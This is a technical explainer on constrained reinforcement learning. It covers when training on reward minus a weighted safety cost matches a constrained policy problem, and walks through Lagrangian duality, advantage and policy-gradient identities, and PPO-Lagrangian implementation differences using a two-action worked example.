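# Weighted sums of reward and safety cost as substitutes for constrained policies, and where the equivalence fails

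## The constrained problem and its weighted-sum form

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and over many attempts shifts toward behaviour that scores well. Many tasks also have a cost that must stay low, such as collisions, energy use or unsafe answers. Constrained reinforcement learning measures this cost separately and sets a limit on it. A common shortcut multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts it from the score, and trains on the result. Ordinary methods can then be used, but whether their answer also solves the original problem depends on the weight, the shape of the problem and the training code.

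### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent, the program that makes the decisions, is in a state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and sensor readings, the action a motor command, and the reward one point per parcel delivered.

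A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks one action per state and stochastic otherwise. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each collects, with later rewards counting for less:

J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. E is the expected value, an average over the randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy's choices. An optimal policy for an MDP is one with the highest J_R.

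A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the environment as issuing this cost at every step, separately from the reward. Discounting and averaging the costs in the same way as the rewards gives J_C(π), the expected total cost. The designer also sets a threshold d, the highest expected cost allowed. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the CMDP the de facto standard for describing which policies a constraint permits. Their simulated robots incur a cost of 1 whenever they do something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. The simulator doesn't supply a threshold, because Ray and his co-authors think the human designer should choose it.

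### Two problems side by side

The constrained problem is:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The weighted problem, for some number λ ≥ 0, is:

maximize J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)

The constraint can also be written as a lower bound on the expected total of a second reward, as in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* and in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Negating both that reward and the bound gives the version above.

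The weighted problem is an ordinary MDP in disguise. Expectations and sums are linear, so subtracting λ times the total cost from the total reward gives the same number as subtracting λc from r at every step and then adding up:

J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) = E[ (r₀ − λc₀) + γ(r₁ − λc₁) + γ²(r₂ − λc₂) + … ]

The right-hand side is the expected return for a single reward, r − λc. The states, actions and transition probabilities are unchanged, so any existing method for unconstrained policy optimization applies, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Combining reward and cost this way relies on their sharing one discount factor. If costs were discounted at a different rate from rewards, the weight on cost would have to change from one time step to the next.

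Forming r − λc is a case of scalarization. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a scalarization function as any map from a list of returns to one number, and describes the linear kind, a weighted sum, as by far the most popular for MDPs with several objectives. Combining r and c non-linearly into a single reward cannot succeed where every weighted sum fails, because a theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that if a single reward can replace an objective that combines several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can replace it too.

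The threshold d does not appear in the weighted problem. Maximizing the Lagrangian, J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ fixed gives the same optimal policies, because it differs from J_R − λJ_C only by λd, which is the same for every policy. If one designer tolerates 0.3 collisions per trip and another tolerates 0.03, but both pick λ = 5, they have posed the same problem. To get different policies they need different weights, which they cannot work out from the weighted problem alone.

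### Weights, multipliers and thresholds

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the simulated robots above, illustrates the choice with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. A designer can fix the amount of the fine before training, but reckless driving then remains profitable if the pay per trip is high enough. Alternatively, the designer can set an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

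A designer who fixes the weight has to decide how much reward one unit of cost is worth. Sometimes a real price provides this exchange rate. More often the designer has a tolerable level of harm in mind and has to guess which exchange rate will produce it. Ray and colleagues object that there is no invertible map between a safety specification and the right trade-off parameter, at least none that anyone can check before training. A penalty that is too small yields unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything.

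Roy and colleagues measured how much harder it becomes to guess good weights as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents satisfied it and many also navigated well. With the terrain requirement added, two of the 49 agents met both requirements and still did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents succeeded. A designer can therefore spend hundreds of training runs without finding good weights, though a grid of seven values per requirement is too coarse to prove that none exist.

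Tuning for a single requirement is far less work, because one can narrow the range for the weight from both sides. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Bisection took seven full training runs to find an acceptable coefficient.

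A weight that works for one algorithm also may not work for another. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several learning algorithms, and a controller that plans ahead with a model, on heating a building. At the same weight, they could differ widely in energy use and comfort violations, especially for weights between 0.02 and 0.16. Yet each algorithm could achieve nearly the same trade-offs between energy use and comfort violations by using different weights.

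A multiplier is a weight that the training procedure raises while the expected cost exceeds d and lowers while it is below d. The designer no longer has to guess the weight but must supply d and settings such as how fast the multiplier changes. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), another study of heating control, uses the same reward for both set-ups, subtracting a violation term with a coefficient of 0.6λ. The fixed penalty holds λ at 1, while the multiplier version raises λ whenever the average violation in training exceeds a threshold and lowers it otherwise. The study also includes a method with no counterpart in the weighted sum. Before each action takes effect, a model predicts which actions would meet the requirement, and the system replaces the chosen action with the nearest of those. For this method, the designer must supply a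 model whose predictions are reliable.

The terminology does not help much in telling these apart. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) places its method in the Lagrangian tradition, but it sets the multiplier by hand and never updates it, so the multiplier is a fixed weight by the definitions above.

Choosing thresholds can also involve guesswork. Roy and colleagues point to earlier experiments that required training an agent without constraints first to learn what range of costs was typical. They propose a cost of 1 when a specified behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. After dividing out the discounting, the threshold is a frequency, such as "on forbidden terrain at most 1% of the time", which a person can choose without having seen the system run.

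In return, a stated threshold provides something to check the finished policy against. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a safety requirement just as raising its threshold would, but can look like routine tuning. They limit this complaint to non-negotiable requirements. For a soft preference, where a little more harm is acceptable in exchange for enough benefit, they think a penalty may be the better formulation. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which further reductions in cost make the system no safer in any useful sense. The constrained problem can represent that point with d, whereas in the weighted problem each unit of cost removed is worth λ, however low the cost already is.

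Neither formulation helps if c measures the wrong thing. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that it only moves the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost function. Ray and his co-authors conjecture in reply that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" should at least carry over from one task to the next, while a reward for assembling widgets will not.

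### A two-action example

The smallest useful case has one state, one step and two actions. The fast action earns reward 10 at cost 1, and the safe action earns reward 4 at cost 0. The threshold is d = 0.3. Discounting has no effect because there is only one step.

A policy here is just a number p, the probability of the fast action. Its expected reward and expected cost are:

J_R = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

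J_C = 1·p + 0·(1 − p) = p

The constraint J_C ≤ 0.3 therefore means p ≤ 0.3. Expected reward rises with p, so the constrained optimum is p = 0.3, with value 4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8.

Since the cost is either 1 or 0, the threshold allows the fast action in at most three runs out of ten. The only deterministic policies are always choosing the fast action, which earns 10 but breaks the constraint, and always choosing the safe action, which meets the constraint and earns 4. Randomizing raises the reward from 4 to 5.8. An ordinary MDP never needs randomness, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. A CMDP may need some, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if any policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal one that uses at most one extra action per constraint compared with a deterministic policy. The example has one constraint, and its optimal policy uses one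 extra action.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Papers on CMDPs often call the constrained problem and its Lagrangian form equivalent without specifying in what respect. One thing that matters is the order of optimization. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimizes the Lagrangian over λ for each policy, then maximizes over policies. In that order, the equivalence follows almost directly from the definitions. If a policy violates the constraint, J_C − d is positive, and increasing λ lowers the Lagrangian without limit. If the policy satisfies the constraint, the minimum of the Lagrangian is J_R, reached at λ = 0. The outer maximization therefore ranks the permitted policies by reward and rules out all others.

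*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the word "equivalent", but puts the minimum over λ on the outside. There the policy responds to a given weight, which is much closer to the position of a designer who trains on r − λc. The argument just given no longer applies, and any equivalence has to come from somewhere else. It could mean any of the following:

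- Same optimal value. For a well-chosen λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian equals the highest reward attainable under the constraint. In the two-action example that number would have to be 5.8. A duality theorem guarantees this under mild conditions.
- Same set of optimal policies. Every policy that is best for r − λc also solves the constrained problem, and the reverse. Equal values do not imply this. *ReLOAD* (2023) gives the name "scalarization fallacy" to the belief that one can find the optimal multipliers, build a single reward from them, and expect its solution to solve the CMDP.
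- Same result from training. An actual algorithm, run for a finite time, ends with the policy that the constrained problem calls for.

Training can go wrong even when the mathematics of the optimum is sound. Methods that alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier typically come with guarantees for a mixture, which draws at random from all the policies that training produced. Lu and colleagues note that practitioners instead deploy the last policy, which can oscillate, and that a single policy drawn from the mixture may violate the constraints badly. Results can also depend on how the code combines rewards and penalties. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained agents to reach a goal in a world with lava, using two methods with the same fixed weights. One summed the weighted rewards and penalties before converting the total into an advantage, a measure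 of how much better an action is than the policy's average. The other converted each reward and penalty into an advantage before taking the weighted sum. When the rewards were summed, the smallest nonzero lava weight tested, 0.01, cut lava visits to nearly the minimum. When the advantages were summed, visits fell gradually as the weight rose.

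## How the weight passes through values, advantages and policy gradients

For any fixed policy, the advantage of the single reward r − λc equals the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, and the policy gradient decomposes in the same way. With exact advantages, the lava experiment would therefore have given the same result whether the code summed rewards or advantages. The agents differed because the methods also rescaled their advantages.

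### Values and advantages of a fixed policy

The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total that a policy π collects on average from s onward. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same total when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). These definitions work for any per-step number, and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies them to both the reward and the constraint signal. When the constraint signal is a cost, this gives V_R, Q_R and A_R for the reward and V_C, Q_C and A_C for the cost.

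For the weighted reward r − λc, the value is:

V_λ(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ) | s₀ = s ] = V_R(s) − λV_C(s)

The second equality uses only the linearity of sums and expectations. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, build their training method on this equation. The action value is the immediate signal plus the discounted value of the next state s′, so it splits in the same way:

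Q_λ(s, a) = r − λc + γE[V_λ(s′)]

= (r + γE[V_R(s′)]) − λ(c + γE[V_C(s′)])

= Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a)

Subtracting V_λ from Q_λ gives the advantage:

A_λ(s, a) = A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)

These steps hold even if π performs poorly or λ is the wrong weight. Each additional cost adds another term. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns rules written in temporal logic into per-step costs, gives each cost its own multiplier, and subtracts the weighted cost advantages from the reward advantage.

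In the two-action example, suppose the policy picks the fast action with probability p = 0.5. Its expected reward is 7 and its expected cost is 0.5. The fast action earns 10 at cost 1, so A_R = 3 and A_C = 0.5. The safe action has A_R = −3 and A_C = −0.5. At λ = 4, the formula gives the fast action a combined advantage of 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. Under the weighted reward, the fast action is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the safe action 4, so the policy's average is 5 and the fast action's advantage is again 6 − 5 = 1.

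### The policy gradient

Policy gradient methods represent the policy with parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and move θ in the direction that raises the objective fastest. The policy gradient theorem expresses this direction in terms of advantages. The following derivation works for any per-step signal f, whose expected discounted total is J_f.

J_f is an average over trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the policy can produce. Changing θ changes the probability P(τ) of each trajectory τ. Since ∇P = P∇log P, the gradient is itself an average over trajectories:

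∇J_f = E[ ∇log P(τ) · Σ γᵏfₖ ]

P(τ) is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's action probabilities, and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on θ, so ∇log P(τ) = Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ). Estimating the gradient therefore doesn't require knowing how the environment works. The term ∇log π(a|s), called the score, is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s.

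The score has an average of zero over the policy's own actions, because action probabilities always sum to 1:

Σₐ π(a|s)∇log π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Any quantity that is already settled when the agent reaches sₜ therefore contributes nothing when multiplied by the score at time t. This removes the signals collected before time t, which leaves γᵗQ_f(sₜ, aₜ) as the multiplier of each score. It also permits subtracting V_f(sₜ), which depends on the state but not on the action. The result is the policy gradient theorem:

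∇J_f = E[ Σ γᵗ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)A_f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

An equivalent form averages over state-action pairs, weighted by the discounted frequency with which the policy visits them, its occupancy measure.

Applying the theorem to reward and to cost gives the gradient of the Lagrangian:

∇[J_R − λ(J_C − d)] = ∇J_R − λ∇J_C

= E[ Σ γᵗ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)(A_R(sₜ, aₜ) − λA_C(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The reward and cost terms of the policy gradient use the same scores on the same trajectories, so one batch of experience serves for both. By the identity for advantages, the reward term minus λ times the cost term is exactly the policy gradient of r − λc. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the parameter update is linear in λ, since it is the ordinary step for the reward minus λ times a step that would increase the cost.

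The two-action example needs only one parameter, the logit θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The score is 1 − p for the fast action and −p for the safe one. At a general p, the fast action has A_R = 6(1 − p) and A_C = 1 − p, and the safe action has A_R = −6p and A_C = −p. Averaging score times combined advantage over the two actions gives:

p · (1 − p) · (6 − λ)(1 − p) + (1 − p) · (−p) · (−(6 − λ)p) = p(1 − p)(6 − λ)

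Differentiating J_R − λJ_C = 4 + (6 − λ)p directly gives the same result, since dp/dθ = p(1 − p). Training pushes the policy toward always choosing the fast action when λ is below 6, and toward always choosing the safe one when λ is above 6. At λ = 6 the gradient is zero for every p, so a policy that starts at p = 0.5 stays there even though the constraint requires p ≤ 0.3.

### Why the threshold drops out

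The term λd is the same for every policy, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero.

The threshold still drops out of the advantage if it is spread over the steps. Ding and colleagues spread it by treating the whole Lagrangian as the value of one per-step signal. For a cost limit, that signal is r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d), since the infinite discounted sum of (1 − γ)d equals d. Adding a constant k to the signal at every step raises every V and Q by k/(1 − γ), so the advantage does not change. *SoNIC* (2024), which trains robots to move among pedestrians, makes the same observation for a threshold spread over an episode of T steps, where the constant is λd/T.

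*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its cost advantage from c − d instead of c, with the stated aim of making the advantage positive when the vehicle is over its power budget. An exact advantage cannot do that, because its average over the policy's own actions is zero in every state, however much power the vehicle uses. The comparison with the budget affects training through the multiplier.

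Subtracting a constant at each step changes the optimization problem when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. In r − λ(c − k), the constant adds a bonus of λk per step. With λ = 6 and k = 0.01, the bonus is 0.06, so a robot that finishes in 100 steps instead of 200 misses out on 6 points, ignoring discounting. Roy and colleagues warn that, with bonuses in general, the agent may delay the end of the episode to collect more of them. Subtracting d once from the total cost avoids this effect.

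### Conditions for the identity

Writing the Lagrangian as one reward requires the reward and cost to have the same discount factor. If the discount factors differ, one can still compute ∇J_R and ∇J_C separately and subtract the weighted cost gradient from the reward gradient.

A more common mismatch is between the cost in the constraint and the cost in the advantages. Ray and colleagues limit the undiscounted number of unsafe steps to 25 per 1,000-step episode. Roy and colleagues compare their threshold with a plain average over the batch, but train their cost estimates with a discount factor below 1 for numerical stability. At γ = 0.99, the cost of a collision 100 steps after an action is multiplied by 0.37 in that action's advantage, and the cost of one 500 steps after it by less than 0.01. Training then follows the gradient of a cost that counts later collisions less than the constraint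 does.

Costs also have to add up over time. A limit on the highest motor torque in an episode isn't a sum of per-step costs, so there is no c to subtract from r. Tessler and colleagues allow constraints that are general functions of the costs along a trajectory. They train the policy on a discounted sum of per-step costs as a stand-in, and adjust the multiplier using the real constraint. In tests on six simulated robots, the real constraint limited average torque to 25%. Final torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, with three robots slightly over the limit. Their convergence guarantee assumes that every policy at a local minimum of the stand-in cost satisfies the real constraint, which a designer has to justify for each task.

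The last requirement concerns estimated advantages. In practice a critic, usually a neural network, learns to predict V, and training compares its predictions with what happened. Generalized advantage estimation starts from one-step surprises:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then adds up later surprises with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γκ)δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The trace parameter κ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate uses the observed signal before relying on the critic. (Most papers write it as λ, and *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025) uses λ for both this parameter and the multiplier.) The formula is linear in the signal and the critic's predictions, so if reward and cost share κ, then Â_R − λÂ_C equals, for every sample, the estimate for r − λc with V_R − λV_C as the critic.

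OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses one discount factor but lets the user set different trace parameters for reward and cost. With perfect critics, this choice would affect only the noise, because every surprise after the first has an expected value of zero. Real critics make errors, so the cost trace parameter κ also changes the weight of cost relative to reward. Suppose the cost critic predicts no collisions anywhere and γ = 0.99. A collision ten steps after an action enters its cost advantage with a factor of 0.54 if κ = 0.95, and 0.90 if κ = 1. At the same λ, the penalty for that collision is therefore 1.7 times as large with κ = 1.

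### Optimal values do not add

Everything so far compared reward and cost under one policy. The subtraction generally fails for optimal values, because the policy that earns the most reward is usually not the policy that incurs the least cost. In the two-action example the highest reward is 10 and the lowest cost is 0. At λ = 7 subtracting them gives 10, but no policy achieves that. The fast action is worth 10 − 7 = 3 and the safe action 4, so the optimal value is 4. Taking both numbers from the reward-maximizing policy gives 3, which is correct for that policy but below the optimum. In general:

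max (J_R − λJ_C) ≤ max J_R − λ min J_C

The two sides are equal only if a single policy attains both extremes on the right (or if λ = 0).

This can lead to wrong decisions once there is more than one step. Suppose the agent first chooses between stopping, with a reward of 5 and no cost, and entering the two-action problem, which earns nothing by itself. With λ still 7 and no discounting, an agent that learned optimal values for reward and cost separately would value entering at 10 − 7 × 0 = 10 and choose it over stopping. That value combines the reward of going fast with the cost of being safe, and no single action gives both. The best the agent can do after entering is 4, so it should stop.

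Q-learning, which estimates optimal action values directly, must therefore learn from r − λc at the chosen λ. It can't learn optimal values for reward and cost separately and then combine them using whatever weight is chosen later. A policy gradient method avoids this restriction because it alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it slightly. Each evaluation is linear in the reward, even though the improvement is not.

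### One critic or several

Because of the identity, the designer can train either one critic on r − λc or separate critics for reward and cost. Tessler and colleagues use a single critic, whose target changes whenever the multiplier λ does. If a state has an expected future cost of 20 and λ rises from 1 to 1.5, the correct prediction immediately falls by 10, and the critic needs more training to match it. They deal with this by making the critic learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest.

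Separate critics avoid this problem because V_R and V_C depend on the policy but not directly on λ, so training can combine their outputs with the newest multiplier immediately. *SoNIC* and *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* both take this approach. It requires another critic for every constraint, and any error in the cost critic is multiplied by λ in the combined advantage.

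A single critic can be easier to train than separate ones when reward and cost nearly cancel. At λ = 6 in the two-action example, both actions have a weighted reward of 4. The combined value is therefore 4 under every policy, so a critic that has learned it never needs to change. Separate reward and cost critics would have to track 4 + 6p and p, respectively, as the policy changes.

Training one critic on the weighted sum is equivalent to training separate critics for reward and cost if the values are exact. The same holds for critics that are linear in fixed features of the state, provided both set-ups train to convergence on the same data with the same method, because the solution is then linear in the signal. Neural networks have no such guarantee. The experiments by Tessler and colleagues do not show which set-up is better. On a small grid world, their single critic learned faster and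 more stably than optimizing the Lagrangian from whole sampled trajectories, but that comparison did not include separate critics.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used policy gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in one update. PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost and a trained multiplier λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as PPO's objective applied to the advantage A_R − λA_C, which requires few changes to existing code.

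Many implementations use a slightly different quantity:

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code applies this rescaling, though a comment in the same file gives the loss without the divisor. *SoNIC* uses the rescaling to stabilize training. The documentation of FSRL, another open-source library, credits the library's rescaling option to Stooke and colleagues.

The divisor 1 + λ is positive and the same for every state and action, so it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. Dividing the gradient by 1 + λ is the same as dividing the learning rate by 1 + λ. The two coefficients, 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on cost, sum to 1, and their ratio is still λ. In the two-action example with p = 0.5 and λ = 4, the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1. As λ grows, the original gradient p(1 − p)(6 − λ) grows in magnitude without limit, while the rescaled one approaches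 −p(1 − p).

Roy and colleagues were also worried about large multipliers, which can build up when an agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint. They normalize the coefficients on the reward and all the costs to sum to 1. But they note that with many constraints, the reward's share can become so small that the agent hardly improves at its main task while it searches for a policy that satisfies them all. Dividing by 1 + λ has a similar effect, since at λ = 99 the reward's contribution to each step is one hundredth of its usual size.

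The effect of the divisor 1 + λ depends on the optimizer and on which terms the code divides. Some optimizers, such as Adam, already divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant divisor nearly cancels and only changes in λ have much effect. The gradient's direction stays the same only if the divisor applies to the whole policy objective. Many implementations add a bonus for randomness in the policy. If the code divides the advantages but not the bonus, the bonus becomes 1 + λ times as important relative to them, which also changes the optimal policy.

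### PPO's clipped objective

PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates, during which the policy drifts away from the one that collected the data. For each sampled action, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clipped objective, as *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) gives it, is:

L = min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

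The clip function keeps ρ within the stated range, often 0.8 to 1.2 (ε = 0.2). The objective therefore gains nothing more from raising the probability of an action with positive advantage by more than 20%, or from lowering that of an action with negative advantage by more than 20%. Taking the minimum leaves the objective unclipped when the policy has moved the wrong way, so the gradient can still correct it.

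Combining reward and cost before clipping can give a different result from clipping them separately, because the minimum of a sum is generally not the sum of the minimums. For example, the fast action at p = 0.5 with λ = 7 has A_R = 3 and λA_C = 3.5. If an update raises its probability to 0.65, then ρ = 1.3. The combined advantage is −0.5, and clipping ρ at 1.2 gives min(−0.65, −0.60) = −0.65. Clipping separately gives min(3.9, 3.6) = 3.6 for the reward and min(−4.55, −4.2) = −4.55 for the cost, which sum to −0.95.

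The objective's slope with respect to ρ matters more than the objective's value, because the slope determines how strongly the sample pushes the policy. The slope is −0.5 after combined clipping and −3.5 after separate clipping, because separate clipping reduces the reward part's slope to zero and leaves the cost part's slope unchanged.

A third variant clips only the reward part. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* adds its cost term outside the clip, and FSRL also leaves the cost part unclipped. The table applies all three to the fast action, leaving out other processing such as normalization:

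| What the code clips | Objective at ρ = 1.3 | Slope | Objective at ρ = 0.7 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advantage | −0.65 | −0.5 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Reward and cost separately | −0.95 | −3.5 | −0.70 | +3 |
| Reward only | −0.95 | −3.5 | −0.35 | −0.5 |

With a combined advantage of −0.5, the fast action should become less likely. At ρ = 0.7 it is already 30% less likely, and combined clipping stops lowering its probability. Separate clipping raises the probability again, with a slope of 3. Clipping only the reward term keeps lowering it, and nothing in the objective limits how far it falls. FSRL limits the change separately, by ending the updates on a batch once the new policy differs too much from the old one.

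All three variants have the same gradient while ρ stays between 0.8 and 1.2, including the first update on each batch, when ρ = 1. Outside that range, combined and separate clipping still agree if the reward and cost terms would move the action's probability in the same direction. They differ when an action is good for reward and bad for cost, or the reverse, which is the trade-off the constraint is meant to manage. Under the conditions above and without separate normalization, only combined clipping, as in OmniSafe, is the same as running PPO on r − λc. Two studies of "PPO-Lagrangian" may therefore have optimized different objectives, even with identical rewards, costs and multipliers.

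## Why the two problems have the same optimal value

A policy that is optimal for r − λc is always optimal for some constrained problem, though perhaps not with the threshold the designer wanted. Proving the converse, that for a given threshold some weight makes the two optimal values equal, is harder and relies on policies being free to randomize.

### Every weight solves some constrained problem

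The easy direction comes from operations research. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, studied how to divide limited resources among independent activities. His method assigns each resource a nonnegative multiplier, then maximizes the payoff minus the sum of each multiplier times the amount of that resource used. The resulting allocation has the highest payoff among all allocations that use no more of any resource than it does.

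For policies, the result is that if π maximizes J_R − λJ_C for some λ ≥ 0, then π solves the constrained problem whose threshold is J_C(π), the cost that π happens to incur. To prove it, take any policy π′ that costs no more than π. Since π maximizes the weighted objective:

J_R(π′) − λJ_C(π′) ≤ J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)

J_R(π′) ≤ J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − J_C(π′)) ≤ J_R(π)

The second line rearranges the first and then uses the fact that neither λ nor the bracket is negative. The proof requires neither convexity nor a Markov decision process. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, state the result for arbitrary real-valued functions on an arbitrary set. The set could contain every stochastic policy, every parameter setting of one neural network, or five candidate programs.

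Training rarely finds an exact maximum, but a similar result holds for an approximate one. If π's weighted value is ε below the maximum, adding ε to the right-hand sides shows that no policy with the same or lower safety cost has a reward more than ε above π's.

In the two-action example, the optimal policy for any weight below 6 always chooses the fast action, which solves the constrained problem with threshold 1. For any weight above 6, it always chooses the safe action, which solves the problem with threshold 0. Neither policy solves the problem with threshold d = 0.3.

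Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, though he did not claim that it always finds one. *Letters to the Editor* (1965), in the journal that had published his article, disputed the label. It described simple non-convex cases where every weighted problem is easy to solve, but there seems to be no way to combine the answers into even a rough solution of the original problem. These cases are consistent with Everett's theorem, which does not guarantee a solution for a threshold chosen in advance. When the answers are policies, though, they can be combined by randomizing between them, as the policy p = 0.3 does.

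### Testing a policy against a given threshold

Suppose a designer has a threshold d and a policy π that maximizes J_R − λJ_C for some weight λ. The policy is optimal for the constrained problem if it also satisfies:

J_C(π) ≤ d and λ(J_C(π) − d) = 0

The equation means that either the weight λ is zero or the policy's cost J_C(π) equals the limit d. If λ is positive, Everett's original result applies, because it required the cost to equal the limit. If λ is zero, π earns the most reward of any policy, so it also earns the most among policies within the limit. Brooks and Geoffrion added the zero-weight case to cover limits that do not affect the solution.

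At λ = 6 in the two-action example, every policy maximizes the weighted sum. The policy p = 0.3 passes the test, which shows that its reward of 5.8 is optimal. The policy p = 0.2 stays within the limit but fails the test because 6 × (0.2 − 0.3) is not zero.

Brooks and Geoffrion point out that (π, λ) passes this test exactly when it is a saddle point of the Lagrangian, meaning that no other policy gives a higher value when λ is fixed and no other non-negative weight gives a lower value when π is fixed.

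A policy that fails the test can still be informative. Write R*(d) for the constrained optimum, the highest reward attainable with expected cost at most d, and define the dual function as the maximized Lagrangian:

D(λ) = max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ]

For any policy within the limit and any λ ≥ 0, the term −λ(J_C − d) is zero or positive, so the Lagrangian is at least J_R. Therefore D(λ) ≥ R*(d), which means that every nonnegative weight gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum.

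Suppose the designer guessed λ = 7 and got the safe policy, which earns 4. The bound is 4 + 7 × 0.3 = 6.1, so the designer has given up at most 2.1 in reward (the true loss is 1.8). In general, a maximizer that respects the limit loses at most λ(d − J_C(π)). If a real training run misses the maximum by ε, the possible loss increases by ε, and the designer usually doesn't know ε.

The best of these bounds is the lowest. In the two-action example the maximum over policies is at one of the two actions, which gives:

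D(λ) = max(10 − λ, 4) + 0.3λ

| Weight λ | Best action for r − λc | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | 10.0 |
| 3 | fast | 7.9 |
| 6 | either | 5.8 |
| 8 | safe | 6.4 |
| 10 | safe | 7.0 |

The bound falls by 0.7 per unit of weight below λ = 6 and rises by 0.3 per unit above it. Its lowest value, 5.8, equals the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero. If the agent could not randomize, the bound would be the same but the constrained optimum would be only 4, leaving a gap of 1.8.

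### Policies as visit frequencies

To show that the gap is zero in general, it helps to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state instead of by its action probabilities. The occupancy measure of a policy is:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all time steps, and later visits count for less, as with rewards. (Many authors multiply by 1 − γ so that the frequencies sum to 1. Without that factor they sum to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.) Each visit to (s, a) contributes r(s, a) to the reward and c(s, a) to the cost, so both totals are linear in x:

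J_R = Σ x(s, a)r(s, a)

J_C = Σ x(s, a)c(s, a)

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. An agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from another state-action pair. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, this gives one flow constraint per state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′)x(s′, a′)

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. The sum on the right counts arrivals at s from all pairs (s′, a′). Each arrival occurs one step after the visit it came from, so it is discounted by an additional factor of γ.

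Every occupancy measure satisfies these constraints, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* sketches why the converse also holds for finitely many states and actions. Given any non-negative x that satisfies them, define a policy by taking shares:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

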